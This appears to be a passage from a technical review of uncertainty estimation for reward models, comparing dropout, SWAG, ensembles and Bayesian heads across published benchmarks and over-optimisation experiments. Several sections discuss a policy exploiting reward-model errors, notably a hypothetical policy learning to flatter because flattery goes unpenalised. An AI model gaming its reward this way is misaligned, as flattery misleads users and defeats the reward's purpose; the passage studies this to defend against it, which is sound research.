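Classification benchmarks rarely report u. They average the class probabilities over the masks or sampled weights and compare the result with the correct labels. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. If a network is 90% confident about 1,000 images and gets 700 right, the gap for that bin is 0.2.

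The averaged probability contains some information about the spread. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 2 points gives a probability of 0.88. If the lead has a standard deviation of 2 across masks, the average probability falls to about 0.78. But temperature scaling, which divides a finished network's outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data, can also lower confidence without any spread. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that u is right for any particular input.

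Rare errors also hardly change ECE. If a network is completely confident and wrong on one input in 1,000, those errors add at most 0.001 to its ECE, although best-of-n with a large n would find them. Many benchmarks also report the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average negative log of the probability given to the correct label. Confident errors increase NLL sharply. Both measures depend on accuracy as well as calibration, and lower values are better.

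### Graded corruptions

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They then applied 16 kinds of corruption to the test images, each at five intensities. For a third task, predicting clicks on online advertisements from the company Criteo, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

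At low corruption intensities, most methods had similarly small calibration errors on the images. The errors grew with intensity for every method, and the ensemble did best under strong corruption. The table gives the ECE for the median corrupted test set and for the one at the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th | Criteo, median | Criteo, 75th |
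|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Dropout throughout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

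Dropout throughout the network was better calibrated than one ordinary network on all three tasks, often by a wide margin. On Criteo it was also better calibrated than the ensemble, and it had a better Brier score than the ensemble once the probability of replacing a feature passed 60%. These results show that dropout can help under shift.

On the images, however, dropout's calibration deteriorated more than the ensemble's as conditions got worse. Between the median and the 75th percentile on CIFAR-10, dropout's calibration error grew fivefold, while the ensemble's grew threefold. Better calibration also didn't always mean better predictions. On ImageNet, dropout's median Brier score was 0.754, worse than the ordinary network's 0.733 and the ensemble's 0.667. Ovadia and colleagues didn't tune the methods' settings on ImageNet, so a better dropout rate might have improved dropout's score.

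The results for last-layer dropout are more worrying for reward models, because dropout in the head needs the least computation. It helped on ImageNet but was slightly worse than no dropout on CIFAR-10. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave it posts on ten other topics and sentences from a different collection of text. Last-layer and full dropout behaved alike on familiar posts. On unfamiliar text, last-layer dropout gave less uncertain predictions than full dropout and made more confident errors than the ordinary network. One would expect this if the earlier layers map unfamiliar text to ordinary-looking embeddings. Drawing more masks didn't help last-layer dropout much, and most of the gain for full dropout came from the first five masks.

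Good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. On Criteo, temperature scaling even made calibration under shift worse than not using it. Choosing a reward model's dropout rate on held-out comparisons has the same weakness.

None of these corruptions was chosen to raise the network's output, so the tests involve no optimisation. Another experiment comes a little closer because it looks only at inputs where the output is high, though nobody searched for inputs that would fool the classifier. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mixture of those ten and 60 new classes. Even for the ensemble, which did best, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct, whereas a calibrated classifier would get at least 90% of them right. The exact figure depends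 on the mixture, since every sequence from a new class counts as an error.

### Joint predictions

Even accurate probabilities for one input at a time can't separate ignorance from noise. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50% for both. Over two tosses, each of the four possible sequences has a probability of 25% with the fair coin. With the other coin, two heads and two tails each have a probability of 50%, and mixed sequences are impossible. Only a joint prediction of several tosses captures the fact that one toss of the second coin would show which kind it is. In the terms used for reward models, the fair coin's uncertainty is aleatoric and the other coin's is epistemic.

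The Neural Testbed is a benchmark built on this idea. It uses small random networks to label points in two dimensions, and each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 of these points. The score is the KL divergence of the method's predictions from the true probabilities, for single points and for ten points jointly. An ordinary network, dropout and an ensemble all scored about 0.13 on single points. Their joint scores were also close together:

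| Method | Joint loss over ten points |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.947 |

Sampling weights by adding noise to gradient descent needs far more computation than the other methods. Dropout improved on the ordinary network by only about 5% as much as this method did. Plain ensembles did no better than dropout, which fits the theoretical point that their members differ too little where data are missing. Adding a fixed random function to each member corrected much of the problem.

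The test points come from the same distribution as the training points, so this experiment tests uncertainty from lack of data rather than distribution shift. Osband and colleagues also had the methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions and learn from the results. Methods with better joint predictions made better choices, while the quality of single predictions had no significant correlation with success. Thompson sampling, the rule used to choose actions, tends to try uncertain options, whereas a pessimistic reward avoids them. Both require identifying which options are uncertain for lack of data.

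The problems are tiny, and both *The Neural Testbed* and *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describe the benchmark as a sanity check. Failing it is still a bad sign, especially since success doesn't require many networks. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) attaches a small network with two hidden layers of 15 units to an ordinary one and reports better joint predictions than the benchmark methods with less computation.

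### SWAG on images and sentence pairs

Maddox and colleagues, who introduced SWAG, report that it gave test images a higher likelihood than MC dropout, temperature scaling and plain weight averaging did on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also report that it was good at recognising images from outside the training distribution. To see whether SWAG's Gaussian resembles the posterior, they plotted the posterior density of a 164-layer network along the main directions of SWAG's covariance, and the fit was very close. But training had moved the weights in these directions, so the plots can't test the objection that SWAG has too little spread in other directions.

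Mitros and Mac Namee measured calibration on ordinary test images for three network designs and three datasets. SWAG had a lower ECE than the ordinary network in eight of the nine cases, and dropout did in seven. Some of the differences are tiny, and the exceptions can be large, as when SWAG raised one network's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.031 to 0.049.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023) tested SWAG on text. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on either SNLI, which is based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. Each test item has labels from five annotators, who often disagree, so these items resemble preference data more than photographs do. The table gives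 the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the annotators' labels, where lower is better.

| Method | MNLI test, trained on MNLI | MNLI test, trained on SNLI | SNLI test, trained on SNLI | SNLI test, trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Plain weight averaging (SWA) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| SWAG | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

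On the MNLI test, training on the wrong dataset worsened the ordinary model's result by 0.26 and SWAG's by only 0.07. Most of that difference came from averaging, since plain averaging, which has no spread, worsened by 0.10. On the SNLI test, all three methods worsened by about 0.2. Sampling the weights improved on plain averaging by 0.06 to 0.07 without a shift and by 0.08 to 0.10 with one, so the shift increased its benefit only slightly.

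Agreement with the annotators is also a poor test of epistemic uncertainty, because their disagreement is aleatoric. SWAG may have scored well simply by making overconfident probabilities less extreme, as temperature scaling does. Talman and colleagues didn't compare it with temperature scaling, dropout or an ensemble. On SICK, a third dataset with automatically constructed sentence pairs, accuracy dropped to about 57%, and SWAG changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

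### Dropout and SWAG on a language model

Onal and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2, with dropout or sampled weights only in the low-rank adapters. They fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and also tested it on questions from other sources. The shift was fairly small for ARC, another question set, and larger for the law questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison includes published results for a Laplace approximation over all the adapter weights.

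| Method | NLL, OpenBookQA | NLL, ARC-Challenge | NLL, MMLU law | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, MMLU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 0.68 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| Dropout | 0.68 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 0.087 | 0.151 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.68 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 0.090 | 0.158 |
| SWAG | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 0.048 | 0.201 |
| MultiSWAG, five runs | 0.49 | 1.05 | 1.42 | 0.047 | 0.139 |
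| Laplace approximation | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.74 | 0.064 | 0.247 |

SWAG nearly halved the calibration error on familiar questions but increased it by a third on law questions. It was more accurate on law than the ordinary model, 40.1% against 34.4%, but its calibration worsened because its confidence rose even more. A developer who checked calibration only on held-out OpenBookQA questions would have chosen SWAG and ended up with worse calibration on law questions.

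MultiSWAG avoided most of this damage. It was clearly better than the ordinary model on familiar questions and on ARC, and about as good on law. This supports the view that variation between training runs matters more than variation within one run. The Laplace approximation was the best method on ARC-Challenge but had the highest NLL and ECE of the six methods on law, so even a method that takes the amount of data into account can fail when the shift is large.

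Dropout changed almost nothing, probably because the masks affected only the adapters. If masks in a reward model's adapters have equally little effect, the uncertainty estimate u may be close to zero for every answer.

Onal and colleagues also tested whether the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when no answer stands out, could separate unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. Their measure (AUROC) is the chance that a random unfamiliar question has higher entropy than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ARC-Easy, it was 0.78 for both the ordinary model and dropout, 0.72 for SWAG, 0.92 for MultiSWAG and 0.94 for the ensemble. On computer-science questions from MMLU, the ordinary model and dropout scored highest, at 0.89, and SWAG scored 0.81. A pessimistic reward depends on this kind of ranking, and neither of the single-run methods, dropout and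 SWAG, ranked questions better than the ordinary model in these tests.

The ensemble's success on ARC-Easy is puzzling, because its accuracy, NLL and ECE were nearly identical to those of a single model. The experiment is worth repeating before relying on that number. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the differences between methods may be larger or smaller in current models. Entropy also mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, so a hard but familiar question can be mistaken for an unfamiliar one.

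### When more exact averaging does worse

If dropout and SWAG fail because they approximate the posterior badly, a better approximation should help. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow but accurate sampler mentioned earlier. They spread the computation over 512 specialised chips, since a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. On ordinary test data, the nearly exact posterior beat both standard training and ensembles. It also detected unfamiliar inputs well, but it was surprisingly bad at classifying shifted inputs.

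*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that a nearly exact Bayesian model average correctly classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network. On clean images, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points better than the single network. On handwritten digits with added fog, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. One exception was STL-10, a different collection of photographs, where the Bayesian average beat the single network but not the ensemble.

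Their explanation starts with the corners of the digit images, which are always black in the training data.

1. A black pixel has the value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to it never affect the training loss.
2. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior, and each sampled network has random values for them.
3. Fog makes the corners grey. The random weights now multiply non-zero values and send noise through the rest of the network.
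4. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the unused weights towards zero, so a single network ignores the corners.

The same thing happens whenever some linear combination of the inputs is constant in the training data, even if no individual pixel is.

A corner pixel is like the flattery feature in the two-feature reward model, whose weight the Bayesian head left as uncertain as it was under the prior. Random weights on an untested feature make a classifier's average prediction worse, but in a pessimistic reward the disagreement they cause is a useful warning. The nearly exact posterior's poor accuracy under shift therefore doesn't count against its uncertainty estimates, and its success in detecting unfamiliar inputs counts in their favour. A method that keeps untested weights near zero can be accurate on foggy digits and still give no warning about flattery.

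Dropout's poor score in the Neural Testbed is mainly a failure of approximation. The labels there come from a random network much like the ones being trained, so a suitable prior is available, and the sampler that approximated the posterior most closely made the best joint predictions. In the image experiments the sampling was nearly exact, so the problem was the prior. Neither a heavier-tailed prior nor an artificially narrow posterior solved it.

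For a reward model, a better sampler would restore the uncertainty that dropout and SWAG miss, but in directions without data, the prior alone would determine the size of that uncertainty.

Izmailov and colleagues improved accuracy under shift with a new prior that gives first-layer weights a low variance in directions absent from the training data. This is sensible when a feature missing from the training data has almost no effect on the right answer, as with fog in the corner of a picture. Applying the same idea to the two-feature reward model would be a mistake, because flattery can't be assumed to have so little effect. With a prior standard deviation of 0.01 for the weight on flattery, the Bayesian head's u for the flattering answer would fall from about 10 to 0.14.

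## Tests of reward models on fixed preference data

Those experiments did not use reward models, but other researchers have applied the same methods to reward models and tested them on comparisons held out from training. Their results are direct evidence about reward models but only indirect evidence about over-optimisation, because the test answers come from fixed datasets and were not selected for high reward-model scores.

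### Four methods on the same comparisons

The main study of this kind is *RewardUQ*, a February 2026 comparison from ETH Zurich. It tested four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

| Method | What learns from the comparisons | Source of u | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on one frozen backbone | Spread of 20 scores | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of adapters, each with its own linear head | Spread of 8 scores | 4 billion |
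| Dropout (MCD-DPO) | One fully fine-tuned language model | Spread over 20 masks | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on a frozen backbone | Laplace approximation | 32 billion |

Some of the base models were general language models from the Qwen 3 series. The others came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

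Each reward model was trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) or the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). The final test was RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. These pairs don't come from the training datasets, so the test includes some distribution shift.

*RewardUQ* tuned the settings on 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. For dropout, the search covered three learning rates, three KL coefficients and the three dropout rates. All six dropout models did best with the highest learning rate and the lowest KL coefficient tested, and four of them did best with the highest dropout rate. Because these values are at the edge of the search range, a wider search might find better ones, so the results may slightly understate dropout's performance.

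### Confident errors and the ranking score

Every method produces an interval around each score, which is r ± 2u for dropout and the head ensemble and r ± 0.5u for the Bayesian head. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. With dropout, two answers with the same u therefore need scores more than 4u apart. This is a strict requirement, because 4u is 2.8 standard deviations of the difference if the errors are independent.

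Let W be the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. The confident-true rate, CT, is the share that it ranks correctly and confidently, and the confident-false rate, CF, is the share that it ranks wrongly but confidently. The ranking score combines them:

CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

The next table applies this formula to 110 pairs, 100 of which the reward model ranks correctly. The counts in cases A and B come from *RewardUQ*, which uses them to illustrate a simpler version of the score. The last row shows the same model with an error bar of zero.

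| Case | Right, confident | Right, not confident | Wrong, confident | Wrong, not confident | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 0.33 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.52 |
| u = 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.65 |

Here, having no uncertainty estimate gives the best score. At this level of accuracy, avoiding one confident error raises the score as much as 3.4 confident correct predictions, and case A loses 60 of those to avoid eight errors. This weighting may suit the uses *RewardUQ* proposes for the score, such as deciding which pairs to label or which training data to trust. For a pessimistic reward, it penalises confident errors too little, because optimisation selects for them and case B has two and a half times as many as case A.

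A method can get a good ranking score even if u is the same for every answer. At 80% accuracy, marking pairs as doubtful raises the ranking score if the reward model orders more than 30% of those pairs wrongly. Errors are most common when the two answers have close scores, and a calibrated reward model has a 30% chance of error when the scores are 0.85 apart. Setting u to 0.21 for every answer would make the intervals overlap for exactly the pairs closer than that. This would raise the ranking score, although a constant u has no effect on best-of-n or reinforcement learning. A constant u would have been a useful fifth method in the comparison.

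### Calibration of predictions and bounds

*RewardUQ* measures the calibration of predicted preference probabilities with the expected calibration error (ECE) and counts each pair in both orders. Half of the labels are therefore positive, so a reward model that always predicted 0.5 would have an ECE of zero.

A second measure, the bound error, sorts pairs by the upper bound on their preference probability and counts only the amount by which the observed frequency exceeds that bound. It therefore ignores excess width, and it penalizes bounds of zero width only lightly, because with u = 0 the bound error is exactly half the ECE. For tuning, *RewardUQ* set limits of 0.05 on the ECE and 0.01 on the bound error. A reward model with an ECE below 0.02 would meet both limits with no uncertainty estimate.

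The bound error also averages over many pairs. Suppose the upper bound is 0.7 for every pair in a bin, and the true probability is 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the rest. The average true probability is 0.6, which is below the bound, so the bin adds nothing to the bound error even though the bound is too low for half of its pairs. But the guarantee for a pessimistic reward requires λu to cover the error on each answer.

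### How the dropout variant compared

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble when trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. With the generic Qwen 3 models, dropout and the LoRA ensemble did better than the two methods with frozen backbones, but those two improved a lot when they started from a Skywork reward model.

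Dropout's advantage on the generic models probably comes from fine-tuning rather than from the masks. Those backbones were not trained to represent annotators' preferences, and the frozen-backbone methods can't change the embeddings. MCD-DPO fine-tunes the whole model, which should make it more accurate, and higher accuracy raises the ranking score even if u is useless. Isolating the masks' contribution would require comparing their uncertainty estimate with another one, or with a constant, on the same fine-tuned model.

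The Bayesian head's lead fits the theoretical argument that u should depend on how thoroughly the comparisons have tested a direction, but the support is weak because this score mixes accuracy with uncertainty. *RewardUQ* leaves the factor s(1 − s) out of the curvature in the Laplace formula, which keeps the method practical when new labels keep arriving. That factor is never more than 1/4, so without it u is at most half its usual value in well-tested directions. Multiplying u by 0.5 then puts the bounds within a quarter of a Laplace standard deviation of the reward score. Such narrow bounds probably pass the calibration test because the predictions are nearly calibrated without them.

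On a Skywork backbone, the formula also counts at most 273,000 comparisons and treats the features as exactly right. The estimate therefore excludes any error that the backbone learned from its 26 million earlier pairs.

The methods differed little in calibration. For Qwen 3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. The smaller models made many predictions near 0.5, where good calibration is easy. The clearest failure was that of the head ensemble on the generic 32-billion-parameter model, where its bound error rose sharply.

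Larger models brought diminishing returns in the ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As the models grew, the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. This is worrying for any penalty based on u, but the largest dropout model has 4 billion parameters, so the tests don't show whether masks have the same problem at larger sizes.

### Calibrated ensembles with uninformative disagreement

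Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found good calibration but a poor uncertainty estimate. They used human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They built every ensemble member from the same pretrained model, giving each a new random final layer and then fine-tuning all its weights. In the bootstrapped version, they also gave every comparison a random weight of zero or two for each member.

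The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated on new Reddit comparisons and fairly robust on summaries of news articles, which the training comparisons did not include. But the 417-million-parameter model was only about 62% accurate. A calibrated model with that accuracy is also about 62% confident on average, so most of its predictions must have been cautious.

Gleave and Irving then used the members' disagreement to decide which comparisons to label. They repeatedly drew 16 candidate comparisons and labeled the one on which the members disagreed most, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on random comparisons.

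This failure didn't prove that the disagreement was uninformative, since all the comparisons might have been about equally useful. A direct test needs the reward model's error on each comparison, which human labels don't provide. If 60% of annotators prefer the first summary, a prediction of 0.6 is correct even when a single annotator votes for the second. Gleave and Irving solved this problem with an oracle labeller.

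1. Train a model on the full set of human comparisons and use it as the oracle.
2. Draw artificial labels at random from the oracle's preference probabilities.
3. Train a new ensemble on a subset of the comparisons with these labels.
4. On each test comparison, measure the error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.
5. Measure epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, and compute its rank correlation with the error.

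The oracle's probabilities are known exactly, so label noise no longer counts as error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. For roughly normal data, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two randomly chosen comparisons, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

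Adding members helped, and Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands might be enough, which seems optimistic. By the formula given earlier for dropout samples, a standard deviation estimated from three members has a typical relative error of 50%, compared with 11% from 42 members. Some of the improvement may come from this gain in precision, and adding more members trained the same way would only measure the same spread more precisely.

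The correlation with the true error could be lower than the measured one, because the oracle is also a trained model and any blind spot it shares with the ensemble doesn't count as an error. The standard deviation of the scores, which a pessimistic reward would use, might have correlated better with the error than the variance of the probabilities did. That variance barely reflects disagreement about the size of a large lead. If one member puts an answer 5 points ahead and another puts it 9 points ahead, both predict a preference probability above 0.99.

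Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works well with few labels because it stays close to that model, but this also limits how much the members can disagree. This remains a conjecture because they didn't compare the ensemble with one built from separately pretrained models.

If Gleave and Irving are right, dropout should have the same problem to a greater degree. Ensemble members share their pretraining but have separate fine-tuning runs and final layers, while dropout samples come from one reward model and differ only in their masks. This inference isn't certain, because masks throughout the backbone disturb the pretrained features, which fine-tuning may barely change. They mention dropout as a possible way to introduce uncertainty into the pretrained model, but they didn't test it.

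### Choosing and weighting data with dropout

Mehta and colleagues had more success with choosing data. They used the spread of an implicit reward under dropout to select prompts for labelling, and compared this with uniform selection in eight experiments that combined GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B with four datasets. GPT-4o mini did the labelling in place of annotators, and GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers against those of the same models before preference training.

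Selection with dropout gave consistently better results, especially later in training, and Mehta and colleagues report improvements of over 13% relative to the baseline. On a dataset of questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the model trained with dropout selection also abstained somewhat more often when its answer would have been wrong, although abstention was rare with both methods. Mehta and colleagues describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could not run many repetitions.

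It is hard to tell whether the uncertainty estimate caused the improvement, because the method differs from the baseline in two ways. It selects uncertain prompts, and for each prompt it compares the answer with the highest optimistic value against a random one. The second change alone might help, since it puts better answers into the training data.

Mehta and colleagues separated the two changes in a small synthetic problem, where selecting both prompts and answers worked better than selecting answers alone. However, they estimated uncertainty there with a statistical model suited to low-dimensional problems, not with dropout. Their main language-model experiments do not include this comparison. Dropout may also have favoured prompts with long answers, since the spread of an implicit reward tends to grow with answer length.

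*RewardUQ* also lists DORM, a 2025 method that uses MC dropout uncertainty to estimate the quality of each preference example and weight it in training. Better weights could make the reward model more accurate, particularly if some labels are unreliable. But as with choosing what to label, such an improvement would mainly show that the spread helps to sort comparisons, not that it would restrain a policy.

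### Variation between reward models

One way to test u without a gold reward is to train the same reward model again and see how much its scores change. If u is smaller than this variation, it is probably too small even before any optimisation.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, measured the disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. On the preferred answers in RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores ranged from about 3 to 14 (a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 to 3.7 points), and the median variance was above 3 in each category. This disagreement is large enough to matter, because a lead of 1.7 points corresponds to a preference probability of 0.85.

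Some of this variance could come from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore also calculated the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, in which the constant cancels. This variance wasn't zero, so the models differed in how they scored one answer relative to the other.

Banerjee and Gopalan's ten reward models are linear heads on one shared backbone, although they describe the models as independently trained. They first trained the backbone, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, together with one head on about 50,000 comparisons. They then added nine more heads, froze the backbone and trained only the heads, which have 20,480 weights in total. With fixed features, the Bradley-Terry loss of a linear head is convex, so fully trained heads would agree wherever the comparisons determine the weights. Their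 disagreement must come from incomplete training and from the random initial values of weights that the comparisons don't determine. Fine-tuning a separate backbone for each model would add variation that these heads can't capture.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, also report that identically configured reward models give the same answer quite different scores. They attribute this to the small amount of preference data and the randomness of training with few epochs.

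They illustrate the danger with a simulation of three possible answers, in which the worst answer has the noisiest reward estimate. A policy that ignored the noise had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing among the answers at random. A policy that accounted for the variances had a 0.15% chance. However, the second policy was given the correct variances. An estimate that left out the variation between training runs would make the variances too small, so the noisiest answer would look safer than it is.

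A single network's dropout masks can miss this variation because they all come from one training run. A direct test would compare the dropout spread with the spread across training runs on the same answers. *RewardUQ* trains both dropout models and LoRA ensembles but compares their accuracy and calibration rather than the size of u on individual answers.

### Why good calibration can coexist with failure

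*RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy training, arguing that tests of the uncertainty estimate in isolation are a more reliable foundation than expensive end-to-end experiments, whose outcomes also depend on the details of PPO or DPO. This is a fair case for using such tests to find bad estimates early, because an estimate that fails on ordinary answers is unlikely to work on optimised ones. But an estimate that passes may still fail once a policy selects answers for their scores, as the best-of-1,000 calculation showed.

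The fixed pairs also limit which errors a test can reveal. *RewardUQ* removed examples whose prompt and either answer together exceeded 2,048 tokens, to avoid problems with truncated text. If a policy learns to write longer answers, these results provide no information about the error or u at that length.

The two-feature reward model from the theory sections is an extreme example. If none of the test answers contains flattery, raising the weight on flattery from −0.5 to 5 changes no test score, and reducing u on flattering answers from 10 to 0 changes no test interval. The accuracy, the confident-true and confident-false rates, the ranking score and both calibration errors therefore stay the same. But a policy trained against the altered reward model would gain five points for each unit of flattery, with no penalty. The difference would show up only in answers from a policy that had begun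 to flatter.

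## Experiments that optimise a policy against sampled or averaged reward models

Finding errors like the flattery example requires training or selecting a policy against the reward model's score and then checking the results against a better standard. Such experiments provide direct evidence about over-optimisation, but most use ensembles or averaged weights, so conclusions about dropout and SWAG must be inferred from them.

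### Dropout as noise in an image reward

One experiment optimised against a reward with dropout, but it used images. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that makes a picture by removing random noise step by step. Their reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10 using a small network on top of a pretrained image encoder. They didn't need reinforcement learning, because they could calculate how each adapter weight in the image generator affected the finished picture's score and adjust the weights directly.

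In Clark and colleagues' main test with the aesthetic predictor as the reward, each prompt named a common animal. The pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near copies of a single high-scoring image. They tried adding dropout to the predictor to preserve variety, but the pictures still collapsed, even at dropout rates as high as 0.95. They show sample pictures from the dropout test but report no scores for it.

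This is weak evidence against dropout as an uncertainty estimate, because they used dropout only as noise. Jena and colleagues proved that this leaves the policy maximising one fixed reward. Nobody calculated the spread of the sampled rewards or subtracted it from the reward. For the same weights and embedding, the spread from a linear head is 13 times as large at a dropout rate of 0.95 as at 0.1, so a penalty based on it might have changed the outcome a lot, for better or worse.

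The experiment also measured variety rather than error. In a more suitable test from the same work, Clark and colleagues trained the generator on one model of human preferences and scored its pictures with another, to see whether the improvement carried over. Scaling down the adapter weights after training worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty, but they didn't include dropout in the comparison.

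For language models, the decisive experiment would be to subtract the spread estimated by dropout or SWAG from the reward during best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and plot the gold reward against KL. No known experiment does this, either for ordinary reward models or for process reward models, which score the individual steps of an answer, though a small or recent one may exist.

### Averaging the weights of several reward models

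The closest well-tested method to weight sampling is averaging the weights of several reward models into one network. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) did this in three steps in *WARM*.

1. Take a language model already fine-tuned to write summaries, and train a new final layer on the comparisons while the rest stays fixed.
2. From this starting point, fine-tune M reward models on the same comparisons, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. In one variant, the runs also start from different checkpoints of the earlier fine-tuning.
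3. Average the M sets of weights and use the resulting network as the reward model.

This success is surprising because networks trained separately from scratch can't normally be combined this way, even if they start with the same random weights. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained network much less, so separate runs tend to stay in the same low-loss region. Ramé and colleagues checked this by mixing the weights of two reward models in various proportions. The mixed model was at least as accurate as the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. This property is called linear mode connectivity.

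A short calculation shows how weight averaging relates to an ensemble. Write φ̄ for the average weights and φ̄ + δᵢ for the weights of run i. For a given answer,

average of r(φ̄ + δᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + ½ · average of δᵢᵀHδᵢ,

where H is the curvature of the score with respect to the weights. The first-order terms cancel because the deviations δᵢ add up to zero. If the runs are close together, the curvature term is small, and one pass through the averaged network gives nearly the same score as averaging M passes through the separate networks.

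The same cancellation removes the spread between the runs' scores, so the averaged network has no u. To first order, run i's score differs from the average by the gradient of the score times δᵢ, and an ensemble would use the standard deviation of these differences as u.

### Averaging snapshots from one run

Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model training run, such as those from steps 8,000 and 10,000. This was less accurate than averaging models from separate runs. They explain that early checkpoints are not accurate enough, while late ones are too similar to each other for averaging to help much.

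This is the most relevant evidence about SWAG for reward models, because SWAG also relies on checkpoints from one run. If late checkpoints rarely make different mistakes, the spread of their scores will be small even where the reward model is wrong. However, Ramé and colleagues didn't test SWAG itself, which keeps the learning rate high so that the weights keep moving. The checkpoints might have differed more with that schedule. They also measured accuracy on fixed comparisons and didn't train a policy against the single-run average.

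### Which errors averaging removes

Averaging removes errors that differ between runs and leaves errors that all the runs share. Suppose each reward model's error on an answer has variance 1, and a fraction ρ of that variance is common to all M runs. The error of their average score then has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M.

In the earlier example, true quality and reward-model error both had variance 1, and the best of 1,000 answers chosen by a single reward model had an average true quality of 2.3. Averaging six reward models would raise this to 3.0 if their errors were independent, but only to 2.6 if they shared half the error variance. With shared errors, the winner would be overrated by 1.5 points on average, 1.3 of which would come from the error the models share.

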